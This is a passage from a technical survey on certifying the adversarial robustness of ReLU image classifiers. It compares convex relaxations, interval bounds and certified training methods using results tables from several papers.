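Wong and Kolter computed the certified radius of each test image for an ordinarily trained digit classifier with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units. The radius was about 0.007 for correctly classified images, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary greyscale image.

This figure reflects both the network's real weakness and the looseness of the bound. PGD changed the answer on about 80% of the images at ε = 0.1, so their true radius is below 0.1. For a typical image in this group, the true radius is at most about 14 times the certified radius. For the 18% of images on which the attack failed, the experiment gives no upper limit on the true radius.

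The same architecture gave similar results on two other datasets after ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST with ε = 0.1, 18.15% of the test images withstood PGD, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, 16.57% did so with ε = 0.01. The verifier certified none of the images in either dataset. The SVHN result shows that even a radius of 0.01 can be too large for the verifier to certify any image. However, the networks also differ in training data and accuracy, so comparing the two datasets does not isolate the effect of radius.

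Some of the looseness comes from the fast bound rather than the triangle relaxation. Wong and Kolter solved the full linear program for the digit network and compared the result with their fast bound. The gap between them was much larger for a randomly initialised network and an ordinarily trained one than for a network trained with their method. The comparison does not include the true minimum, so it cannot show how loose the linear program is.

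### Experiments that vary width

Very few experiments come close to a clean test of width. Such a test would vary the number of units per layer, keep the depth, data, training method and radius fixed, and compare the computed range with the true one.

The clearest measurement is in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, which varies the width and depth of a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The true range of a large ReLU network is too hard to compute, so the paper uses a local tightness ratio, which compares how fast the true and computed ranges start to grow as ε increases from zero. It checks this ratio against exact values on a smaller digit classifier. Before training, the local ratio for interval bounds fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as the theory for linear networks predicts.

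This experiment isolates the effect of width, but only for interval bounds and only at a vanishingly small radius, where the triangle relaxation is exact. It therefore confirms the width law for interval bounds but does not show how quickly the triangle relaxation gets looser with width.

*Efficient reformulations of ReLU deep neural networks for surrogate modelling* (2026) also varies width on its own. It uses trained networks to replace parts of a power-system model and compares ways of including them in an optimisation problem. The width test uses three hidden layers with a total of 20, 80, 200 or 400 units, always with half of them in the middle layer. The paper evaluates accuracy, tightness and how hard the problem is to solve. This design could separate width from depth, but the task is optimisation over a power system, not certification of a small box around an input. The depth test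 also changes the width of the layers, because it keeps the total at 40 units. The network with one hidden layer has all 40 in that layer, while the one with five has layers of 2, 8, 20, 8 and 2.

*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) compares three kinds of pre-activation bounds on networks of different shapes. The "naive" bounds come from a simple formula. The "weak" and "strong" bounds come from solving optimisation problems, and the strong ones take much longer to compute. For the shallower networks, all three let an exact solver get within 1% of the optimum. With two layers of 800 units, the weak bounds did better than the strong ones, but the strong bounds did best on the deepest networks.

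These results suggest that better pre-activation bounds matter more in deep networks than in wide, shallow ones. That makes sense because the first layer's bounds are exact at any width, and errors build up only in later layers. But the exact solver can split the problem into cases, so its final result is weak evidence of how loose the initial relaxation was.

*Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (Kopetzki and Günnemann, 2020) computes one set that contains the true output set and another that lies inside it, each made up of many convex pieces. Most of its tests vary the depth and keep the width fixed for each dataset. For example, the networks for a dataset of iris flowers have one to five hidden layers of 4 units. On Fashion-MNIST, however, both depth and width change, because the networks have either one layer of 15 units or five layers of 30.

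Width can still cause looseness indirectly in their method. A layer with k unstable units can need 2ᵏ pieces, so the user limits the number of pieces per layer to keep the computation manageable. A limit of 1,024 is enough for ten unstable units. With an eleventh, the method replaces all the pieces with a single box, which is looser. A wider layer is more likely to exceed the limit, so widening a layer can suddenly make the approximation worse.

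Counts of unstable units are also rarely available for several widths of the same network. Raghunathan and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained digit classifier with 500 hidden units, 75% of which were unstable on a typical image, but this figure covers only one width. If the share stayed at 75%, a layer of 2,000 units would have 1,500 unstable units instead of 375. Training a wider network could change the share, though, so the count would still have to be measured.

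Even a full set of counts of unstable units would not measure looseness directly because, as *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* points out, a bound can be exact for a significant portion of inputs despite unstable units. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) argues that no experiment can change only the number of unstable units and keep everything else about a network fixed. Any change to the weights that makes a unit stable also changes the function the network computes, and often its accuracy and true robustness.

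Pruning starts from one trained network and removes weights or units from it. But most pruning methods reduce the number of unstable units only as a side effect, according to *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022). A tighter bound after pruning could therefore come from having fewer units or from the changed weights.

Theoretical work can isolate width more easily. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that exact verification takes polynomial time for ReLU networks of width 1 but becomes intractable at a very small width. This result is about the hardest networks of a given width and doesn't show how loose a convex bound is on a typical one.

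## How training changes the relation

The networks measured so far were either random or trained only to give the right answer. Certified training computes the loss on the relaxed set instead of on the input alone. This loss is lower when the weights keep the relaxed set small, so training counteracts the looseness that width and radius would otherwise cause.

### Computing the loss on the relaxed set

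Ordinary training of a classifier minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one input equals

log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …),

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the margins over the rival classes. The loss falls whenever a margin rises. To make the network robust, we would like to minimise the largest loss anywhere in the box, but finding that loss is as hard as exact verification. Wong and Kolter instead replace each margin with the lower bound from their backward pass. The result is never smaller than the worst loss in the box. (It can be larger even if every lower bound is exact, because different rivals may come closest at different inputs.) The bounds depend on the weights through differentiable formulas, so the usual gradient methods can minimise this loss.

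Training can raise the bounds by increasing the linearised margin at the centre of the box, reducing the penalty for sensitivity to the inputs, or reducing the corrections for unstable units.

For a first-layer unit, the correction is proportional to the gap (r² − c²)/(2r). If r = 1, moving c from 0.9 to 1 reduces the gap from 0.095 to 0, while moving it from 0.1 to 0.2 only reduces the gap from 0.495 to 0.48. For the same change in c, training therefore reduces the gap most in units that are already close to stable. Reducing r shrinks the gap for every unstable unit, by at least half the reduction in r while the unit remains unstable.

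A large radius makes it hard to start this process. Wong and Kolter found that training a digit classifier at ε = 0.1 got stuck for some random initialisations. These runs all converged when they started at ε = 0.05 and increased it in equal steps over the first 50 of 100 epochs. The computation took about five hours on one graphics card, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

### What changes in the network

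The sensitivity penalty falls at the same rate whether a coefficient is large or small, so it tends to push small coefficients to zero. Wong and Kolter attribute the very sparse filters in their trained digit network, some of which contain only zeros, to this effect. Sparse weights also reduce r, so a unit stays stable up to a larger radius.

Few units in this network are unstable. In the first layer, more than half of the units are off throughout the box for an average image. The second layer has more units on than off. In the last hidden layer of 100 units, about 90% are off and hardly any are unstable. A unit that is off throughout the box adds nothing to the output or the error, so for any one image this layer behaves like a layer of about ten units. Among the 500-unit networks that Raghunathan and colleagues tested, those trained on this bound also had a much smaller share of unstable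 units. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* reports that only about 1% of units are unstable in the networks and at the radii that researchers usually study.

Training on interval bounds also removes paths whose effects cancel. Suppose a linear network has two paths from an input to an output, with weight products of 3 and −2. The output changes by 1 when the input changes by 1, but interval bounds allow for a change of 5. If training changes the products to 1 and 0, the network computes the same function and the interval bounds become exact. Both sets of weights have the same ordinary loss, but the second has a lower loss based on interval bounds.

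*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* proves a version of this for linear networks. Under its assumptions, a small training step that reduces the extra loss due to the perturbation cannot reduce the tightness ratio. The theorem assumes that the ratio is the same for every input and output, and that changing the weights changes the exact range by a smaller proportion than the computed range. The second assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, so the measurements on trained networks are more convincing than the proof.

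### Wong and Kolter's trained networks

Wong and Kolter's 2018 experiments gave the first evidence that training can undo the effect of radius. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 units to recognise human activities, using a different radius ε for each network. They then attacked each network at its training radius with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every input by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The certified bound is the share of test inputs without a certificate.

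| ε | Ordinary error | Error under FGSM | Certified bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.20% | 22.20% | 22.80% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 15.74% | 36.62% | 37.09% | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 47.66% | 64.24% | 64.47% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 47.08% | 67.32% | 67.86% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 81.80% | 81.80% | 81.80% | 0 |

The true worst-case error lies between the error under attack and the certified bound, so at every radius at most 0.6% of the test inputs are robust but uncertified. FGSM is a weak attack, and a stronger one could only narrow the difference between the error under attack and the bound.

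Wong and Kolter trained a new network for each radius, so these numbers do not show that the bound for a fixed network stays tight as ε grows. The tight bounds also came with poor accuracy. At ε = 0.25, the network is wrong on nearly half of the unperturbed inputs. At ε = 1, it is wrong on 81.8% of them, and perturbing the inputs adds no errors. A network that gave the same answer for every input would produce the same pattern, because with six activities it would be wrong about five times in six. Such a network is easy to certify at any radius because its output never changes.

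Training gave a much better trade-off at smaller radii. Wong and Kolter compared ordinary and certified training on four tasks, this time using the stronger PGD attack. The last column gives the share of PGD-resistant inputs that the verifier certified.

| Task and ε | Training | Ordinary error | Error under PGD | Certified bound | Survivors certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% | 0% |
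| | certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% | 0% |
| | certified | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% | 96% |
| Activities, 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% | 51% |
| | certified | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% | 99.5% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% | 0% |
| | certified | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% | 90% |

(For the certified SVHN network, the text of the paper gives slightly different figures: 34.52% under PGD and a bound of 42.09%.)

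On MNIST, the network became far more robust, with PGD succeeding on 4% of the images instead of 82%. The bound also became tighter, so the verifier could certify nearly all the images that withstood the attack. The two networks have the same number of units and the same radius, so neither width nor ε can explain why one bound is useless and the other nearly exact.

The price varied a lot between tasks. Ordinary error rose by less than one percentage point on MNIST but more than doubled on Fashion-MNIST.

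Wong and Kolter also trained a network on twelve random points in a square. It had four layers of 100 units, like their random networks. They certified all twelve points at ε = 0.08, and the relaxed set was close to the true set for the one point they plotted. This plot is weaker evidence than the tables because the relaxation was also fairly tight for random networks at similar radii.

### Interval bounds after training

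Certified error rates depend on both margins and looseness, so we cannot tell from them how much of the improvement comes from tighter bounds. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* measures the tightness ratio of interval bounds directly, again using the local ratio. On a small digit classifier, the local ratio was within 0.5% of the exact ratio up to ε = 0.05 and within 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

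The next table compares training methods on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer convolutional network. Radii for colour images are usually given in units of 1/255, which is one brightness step. Adversarial training, which trains on PGD attacks, uses no bounds. COLT searches for attacks inside a relaxed set of hidden activations and doesn't use interval bounds. IBP-R adds a weak penalty based on interval bounds to adversarial training. SABR computes interval bounds for only part of the box, while IBP computes them for the whole box.

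| Training | Ratio at 2/255 | Ordinary / certified accuracy | Ratio at 8/255 | Ordinary / certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% / not given | 0.007 | 69.3% / not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% / 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% / 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% / 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% / 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% / 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% / 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% / 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% / 31.0% |

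Interval bounds are about a thousand times too wide after PGD training at 2/255, but only about 2% too wide after IBP training at 8/255. Networks trained at the larger radius have tighter interval bounds under every method, so training reverses the effect of radius.

A further experiment trained a three-layer network at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. With IBP and SABR, the ratio rose with the training radius until it reached 0.98. With PGD, it hardly changed. Robustness to attacks is therefore not enough to make interval bounds tight; the loss has to include the bounds.

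But tighter interval bounds don't always bring higher certified accuracy. At 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy with a ratio of 0.033, and IBP has the lowest with 0.803. This can happen because the final verifier doesn't rely on interval bounds. The networks trained for the paper were verified with MN-BaB, which constrains several units jointly and splits hard problems into cases. (The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.) A verifier like MN-BaB can handle some of the cancellation that loosens interval bounds, so eliminating all of it lowers accuracy for little benefit.

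At 8/255, by contrast, IBP and SABR certify about three percentage points more than IBP-R, although their ordinary accuracy is lower. In the experiment with many radii, the change came at a similar radius. Training on interval bounds gave lower certified accuracy than PGD training for ε up to 0.005 (about 1.3 brightness steps) and higher certified accuracy from 0.01 (about 2.6 steps).

### Width and depth after training

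Wider networks have looser interval bounds at initialisation, but they usually reach higher certified accuracy after training. The clearest example in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* is a fully connected digit classifier with six hidden layers, trained with IBP at ε = 0.1.

| Units per layer | Tightness ratio | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
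| 100 | 0.871 | 85.70% | 67.71% |
| 200 | 0.857 | 88.42% | 73.77% |
| 400 | 0.803 | 90.31% | 79.89% |

Training removes nearly all of the loosening caused by width here. Going from 100 to 400 units increases the excess in the interval bounds only from about 15% to about 25%. At initialisation, the same increase would double the overstatement at each hidden layer, making the bounds about 64 times looser after six layers.

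The extra units allow the network to have larger margins, which matters more than the small loss of tightness. With larger margins, the network can still get certificates when the gap is larger. The share of test images that are correctly classified but uncertified falls from 18% with 100 units per layer to 10% with 400, even though the interval bounds are looser.

A wide layer also makes it easier to avoid cancellation. The paper shows this with a network that compresses d inputs into k hidden units and then reconstructs them. If the data vary in only k independent directions, k hidden units can reconstruct every data point perfectly. But the perturbation box extends in all d directions, and the compression mixes them. For randomly oriented data with many input dimensions, interval bounds make the reconstructed box about 0.64k times as wide as the original, and even the exact range is about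 0.8√k times as wide. With k = 100, these factors are 64 and 8. If the layer has d units, each can copy one input, and both factors are 1.

A trained network may need many more units than the data seem to require because a narrow layer has to reuse the same units for many purposes, with positive weights for some and negative weights for others. Training can use extra units to separate these roles, which stay mixed when the weights are random.

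In convolutional networks the gain from width is much smaller. The paper compares standard and wider versions of a seven-layer network on three image datasets, with several training methods and radii. Certified accuracy rose in ten of the eleven comparisons, by 0.09 to 1.16 percentage points. The exception was IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where doubling the width lowered certified accuracy from 34.17% to 33.98%, so the paper's claim that accuracy improved in every setting is slightly too strong. The largest gain was for IBP-R at 2/255, from 60.87% to 62.03%.

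As width increased from half to 16 times the standard, interval bounds certified a growing share of training images, though the gains diminished, and the tightness ratio gradually fell. The paper contrasts these results with earlier work on adversarial training, in which greater width improved ordinary accuracy but made predictions less stable under perturbation.

Adding layers does not give the same steady improvement. In networks with 3 to 13 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of training images that could be certified peaked at seven layers. The tightness ratio fell quickly up to that depth and then rose again. The rise was not an improvement overall, because the deeper networks fitted the training data less well. At initialisation, interval bounds loosen exponentially with depth but only as a power of width, so making the bounds usable reduces a deep network's flexibility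 more.

### Why looser bounds often train better networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with a perfect optimiser, training would work best with the tightest available relaxation. If one relaxation is always tighter than another, it certifies every input that the looser one certifies. The best weights for the looser relaxation therefore do at least as well under the tighter one, whose own best weights could do better still.

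Training with a tighter relaxation often produces lower certified robustness. For example, the hBox relaxation is strictly tighter than interval bounds, but training on it gives worse results. The problem must then lie in the search for good weights. Jovanović and colleagues explain it by whether the bounds change continuously with the weights and how sensitive they are to small changes in the weights.

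The area rule that CROWN and DeepPoly use to choose the lower line can make the loss discontinuous. Suppose the margin is the output of one unstable unit with ℓ = −1. If u is just below 1, the rule gives the line z ≥ 0, and the margin's lower bound is 0. If u is just above 1, the rule gives z ≥ a, and the bound drops to −1. A tiny change in the weights can thus make the loss jump sharply. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump, so a step that should reduce the loss can increase it. Interval bounds give a lower bound of 0 in both cases.

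Continuity cannot be the whole explanation, because Wong and Kolter's slope u/(u − ℓ) changes continuously as a unit goes from off to unstable to on, but their bound is still hard to train with at large radii. The bound's sensitivity to the weights probably matters more in this case. The slopes in each layer depend on ℓ and u, which depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so one weight affects the final bound in many ways. Interval bounds depend on the weights more simply, since they are a piecewise linear function of one layer's weights when the weights of all other layers are fixed.

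The measurements of tightness suggest another reason. The triangle relaxation is exact for stable units no matter how much their paths cancel, so training on it does not penalise cancellation until some units become unstable, whereas training on interval bounds penalises it even when every unit is stable. This makes the resulting network easy to verify with almost any method, though the network may be simpler than robustness requires.

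*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) also attributes the success of the loosest relaxations to their smoothness and continuity. It cites more recent work that tries to overcome the optimisation problems of tighter relaxations, partly because networks trained with these can represent more functions. One approach smooths the training loss, which should help if discontinuities are the obstacle. Most leading methods for standard ReLU networks still use interval bounds in training and tighter relaxations for final verification.

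### Training on part of the box

Training with interval bounds over the whole box makes the network simpler than necessary, especially at small radii. SABR reduces this effect by computing the bounds over a smaller box, of half-width λε, around an adversarial input. It is the same as IBP when λ = 1 and PGD training when λ = 0.

The training loss is then no longer guaranteed to exceed the worst loss in the full box, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. Any certificates are still valid, because the final verifier checks the full box.

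*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* varied λ, the ratio of the propagated box's size to the perturbation radius ε, for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. As λ fell from 1, both ordinary and certified accuracy rose until λ reached 0.4, where the tightness ratio dropped below 0.5. In a separate experiment on a smaller network, the tightness ratio depended mainly on the box size λε and little on ε itself. A network trained to resist large perturbations can therefore have loose interval bounds if training propagates only small boxes.

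Other methods also combine attacks and bounds. MTL-IBP adds the loss under attack, weighted by 1 − α, to the loss from interval bounds over the whole box, weighted by α. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, so that the attack's underestimate can offset some of the intervals' overestimate. De Palma considers it crucial that the mixture can be adjusted continuously between attacks alone and bounds alone.

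In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) show that the interval loss may need little weight. They lowered that weight, α, from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with ε = 1/255. As α fell, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. After the drop, the network was probably still robust to attacks, but the verifier could no longer prove it.

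### Certified accuracy in 2026

Melis and colleagues introduce AD-CERT, which combines the interval loss with a teacher network. The teacher has the same architecture as the certified network and was trained adversarially. AD-CERT trains the certified network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones. The table compares its results with those of IBP and the teacher. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

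| Benchmark and ε | Certified, IBP | Certified, AD-CERT | Under attack, AD-CERT | Ordinary, AD-CERT | Ordinary, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.26% | 98.53% | 98.55% | 99.25% | 99.47% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.80% | 93.98% | 94.64% | 98.85% | 99.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 79.21% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28% | 35.84% | 36.69% | 53.69% | 73.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82% | 28.19% | 31.14% | 40.06% | 46.78% |

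These are the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. The verifier combines linear bounds with case-splitting, so they do not measure how many images a single convex relaxation could certify.

On CIFAR-10, training that mixes attacks with interval bounds certifies more images than pure interval training (IBP) at a radius of 2/255, but about as many at 8/255. At 2/255, the five mixed methods in the comparison certify between 63.6% and 65.1% of the images, while IBP certifies 56.0%. At 8/255, they certify between 35.2% and 35.9%, and IBP certifies 35.3%. One likely reason is that these methods need nearly as much tightness as IBP at the larger radius. SABR's ratio of 0.950 at 8/255, in the smaller network discussed above, is consistent with this.

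The remaining looseness is also small at 8/255, where 0.85% of the images withstand AutoAttack without receiving a certificate, compared with 3.3% at 2/255. By this measure, the verifier is tighter at the larger radius. The tradeoff is that the network at this radius is about 20 percentage points less accurate on clean images than its teacher.

The adversarially trained teachers are much harder to verify than the networks trained with their help. Melis and colleagues tried to verify the first ten images for each teacher and found no certificate within 1,000 seconds per image. De Palma ran a larger test on 500 images. For his CIFAR-10 teachers, he certified 1.2% of images at a radius of 2/255 and none at 8/255, compared with 64.4% and 35.8% for the networks trained with their help. For the TinyImageNet teacher, he certified 17.4% at a radius of 1/255. Adversarial training can therefore leave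 a network partly verifiable if the radius is small enough and the verifier can split cases.

De Palma's own method, CC-Dist, also uses a teacher, but the network learns to match the teacher's activations before the last layer instead of its class probabilities. Over six runs at 2/255, CC-Dist averaged 81.59% ordinary accuracy and 64.43% certified accuracy. The same method without a teacher averaged 79.83% and 63.51%. At 8/255, the teacher raised ordinary accuracy from 54.13% to 55.18%, but certified accuracy hardly changed. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist certified only 14.12% of the images at 1/255.

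The choice between AD-CERT and CC-Dist depends partly on whether certificates or ordinary accuracy matter more. When Melis and colleagues trained both with the same teachers and software, CC-Dist was on average 1.7 percentage points more accurate on clean images, but the share of images it certified was 3.5 points lower. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap in certification. In the published results, AD-CERT's lead in certification is only 0.3 to 0.5 points. At a perturbation size of 8/255, that lead is no larger than the uncertainty De Palma reports for his average.

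Both papers treat the loss of standard accuracy as an unsolved problem. De Palma writes that "verifiability still comes at a significant cost in standard performance". Melis and colleagues call the difference between teacher and student at larger radii an important problem for future work. De Palma hopes higher-capacity teachers will help but suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at a radius of 8/255.

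The best evidence for this suspicion is SortNet, a network built from sorting operations instead of ReLUs. By design, none of its scores can change by more than the largest change in any input coordinate, so a prediction is certified if its margin is above 2ε. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, 4.6 points more than AD-CERT, and its ordinary accuracy is also slightly higher, at 54.84%. But at 2/255, it certifies 56.94%, about eight points fewer than AD-CERT.

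## What tighter relaxations recover

Training tightens the bounds by changing the network, but a verifier that receives a finished network can only change the relaxation. Solving the triangle relaxation's linear program exactly can remove the looseness that faster bounding methods add. The triangle relaxation bounds each ReLU's output using only that ReLU's pre-activation, so removing its own looseness requires constraints that involve more variables.

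### The limit for relaxing units separately

Salman and colleagues put most of the efficient verifiers that existed in 2019 into one framework, including interval bounds, Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly, and Wong and Kolter's bound. Each verifier keeps every unit's output above a convex function and below a concave function of that unit's pre-activation alone. Since the triangle is the smallest such region for a ReLU, no method in the framework can give tighter bounds than a linear program over triangles whose bounds ℓ and u also come from linear programs. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

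Skipping the relaxation and forming the dual of the original, non-convex problem does not give a tighter bound. Salman and colleagues prove that the dual's best value is the same as the linear program's. The dual replaces the network's equations with penalties for violating them, which splits the problem into one small minimisation per unit, each of a linear function of a and z over the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over the graph as over the triangle, so the dual has the same effect as the triangle relaxation.

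Computing the limit takes a lot of processor time because every hidden unit needs its own linear programs for every image. Salman and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 units and ten images would require about 100,000 programs, or 11 days on one processor. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

One of these experiments tests a fixed network at several radii, whereas Wong and Kolter's tables cover retrained networks. The network is a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained in the ordinary way. The table gives the share of test images that each method certified and the share that withstood PGD. The exact solver had a one-hour limit.

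| ε | Fast bound | Linear programs | Exact solver | Withstood PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 6.0% | 46.6% |

The linear programs certify 82% of the images that withstand the attack at ε = 0.02, but only 4% at 0.05. Some of this fall may be real weakness in the network. The exact solver ran out of time on most of these images at 0.05, so the true share of robust images there could be anywhere from 6% to 47%. But at 0.03, at least 17% of all test images are provably robust and not certified by the linear programs. Solving the programs exactly instead of using Wong and Kolter's fast bound raises the certified share by 9 to 10 percentage points at the two smaller radii and hardly at all at the largest.

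Even with exact pre-activation bounds, relaxing the units separately leaves many robust images uncertified. For a PGD-trained network with one hidden layer of 500 units, the linear programs certified 39.9% of the images at ε = 0.1, while the exact solver certified 69.2%.

Certified training changes how much a tighter relaxation recovers. Salman and colleagues trained networks of the same two-layer shape on Wong and Kolter's bound, and the exact solver finished every image, so the true share of robust images is known. At training radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the linear programs fell short of that share by 2.8, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points, while the fast bound fell short by 3.9, 5.3, 7.0 and 4.7. At large radii, nearly all the looseness on these networks came from the fast bound, and the triangle relaxation itself was almost exact.

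### Width at the limit

In a second experiment, which comes close to the test of width missing elsewhere, Salman and colleagues multiplied the number of filters and fully connected units in a convolutional digit classifier by 1, 2, 4 or 8. For ten images per network, they searched for the largest radius that the linear programs could certify and the smallest radius at which a PGD attack succeeded. The table gives the ratio of the PGD radius to the certified radius, calculated from the median gaps they report.

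| Width | Untrained | Ordinary training | PGD training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 8 | not given | 3.3 | 2.3 | not given |

The gap grew with width in the untrained, ordinarily trained and PGD-trained networks, but not in those given certified training. Making the ordinarily trained networks eight times wider lowered the average certified radius from 0.017 to 0.013 and raised the average radius at which PGD succeeded from 0.040 to 0.048. In fully connected networks with nine hidden layers, going from 100 to 500 units per layer also raised the ratio between these two radii, from 2.3 to 2.7 after ordinary training and from 2.8 to 4.8 after PGD training.

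These ratios understate how fast the bound loosens with width. The search lowers ε until the certificate succeeds, and fewer units are unstable at a lower ε. A wide network therefore loses some certified radius, whereas its margin bound might have become much looser if ε had been held fixed.

On CIFAR-10 the trend is much less regular. As the width doubled twice, the ratio rose steadily for untrained networks, but for ordinarily trained ones it went from 1.6 to 2.1 and then down to 1.5. The results for trained networks are too noisy to show how the ratio changes with width, because they come from ten images and one network per setting and use an attack's estimate in place of the true radius.

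Solving the linear programs exactly certified radii 20% to 28% larger than the fast bound did across the four widths of the ordinarily trained digit classifier. The improvement showed no clear trend with width, while the gap between the certified radii and those at which the attack succeeded kept growing as the networks got wider.

### Using all the inputs of a unit

The triangle bounds a unit's output using only its pre-activation a, a weighted sum of the unit's inputs, so it treats all inputs that give the same sum alike. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) instead take the convex hull of the output together with all the unit's inputs, each with its own lower and upper bound. Their relaxation still covers only one unit, but it falls outside the framework above.

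The two lower limits stay the same, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a. The single upper line becomes a family of upper limits. To build one of them:

1. Start with every input at the end of its range that makes a largest, so that a = u.
2. Move inputs to their worst ends one at a time, and stop just before a would become negative. Call the inputs moved so far the set I, the value reached v, and the input that would have made a negative h.
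3. The output is then at most the sum, over the inputs in I, of what each contributes above its worst end, plus v times the fraction of its range by which h lies above its own worst end.

The larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 can be written as x₂ + z, where z is the ReLU of a = x₁ − x₂. The tighter relaxation gives z ≤ x₁ and z ≤ 1 − x₂. The second inequality limits the output x₂ + z to at most 1, which is the exact maximum, while the triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 1.5.

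Different orders of moving the inputs give different limits, and a unit with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰ of them. But a verifier needs only those that its current solution violates. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that the most violated one can be found in time proportional to the number of inputs. A slightly slower version of the search finds the right order by sorting the inputs by how far each lies along its range. The verifier solves the triangle's linear program, adds the violated limits and solves again. This is the cutting-plane method, which removes false points from a relaxation as they turn up.

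The possible gain from the new relaxation depends on where in the box the false point lies. The relaxation is exact at a corner, because a corner is not a mixture of other points in the box. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each between −ε and ε, with n even. At a corner where half the inputs are ε and half are −ε, the pre-activation and output are both 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to nε/2. The new relaxation removes this entire error. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove in general that the advantage can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

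The new limits don't tighten the relaxation at the centre of the box. If every input is the same fraction t of the way from its worst end to its best, each new limit equals tu, the height of the triangle's upper line. The gap at the centre, where t = 1/2, is therefore still (r − |c|)/2.

The lower limits on looseness derived earlier for random layers therefore still hold, because they used only the centre of the box. In the random layer with summed outputs, 10,000 units and 100 inputs, the triangle relaxation gave a maximum of 504,000, while the true maximum was at most 59,000. Using all the inputs of each unit cannot bring the bound below 500,000. When the output weights have both signs, the overstatement still grows with width at least as fast as √m.

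The identical pair is a small example of this. Both units compute ReLU(x) from the single input x, so the new limits add nothing to the triangle, and the computed difference stays at ±ε/2.

### Relaxing units jointly

Bounding the pair tightly requires a constraint that links the two outputs. According to Mao and colleagues, Singh and colleagues introduced the first relaxation of this kind, k-ReLU, in 2019. It relaxes the pre-activations and outputs of up to k unstable units in a layer together. Mao and colleagues use the identical pair as an example. All its possible outputs satisfy z₁ = z₂, and so does every weighted average of them, so the joint relaxation gives exactly 0 for z₁ − z₂.

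The gain depends on information about how the pre-activations vary together. Salman and colleagues prove that if the verifier has only a separate range for each pre-activation, the convex hull of a whole layer is the product of the individual units' triangles. A joint relaxation of the pair without the constraint a₁ = a₂ would again give ±ε/2 or a looser bound.

Stable units and inputs can also affect how tight a relaxation is. In the network for the larger of two numbers, only one unit is unstable, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle for every k and gives an upper bound of 1.5. Mao and colleagues therefore study a stronger version that relates the outputs in a group to every pre-activation in the layer, including those of stable units. In this network, one stable unit passes x₂ forward, and the stronger version gives the exact maximum even with k = 1.

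The computation needed rises steeply with width. The hull of k unstable units may have to cover 2ᵏ on/off patterns, and the number of possible groups of k units grows as the kth power of the number of unstable units. The 500-unit network that Raghunathan and colleagues tested had about 375 unstable units on a typical image, which makes 70,125 pairs and 8.7 million triples. Doubling the number of unstable units would give about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples. A verifier therefore has to choose small groups to relax jointly and treat the remaining units separately.

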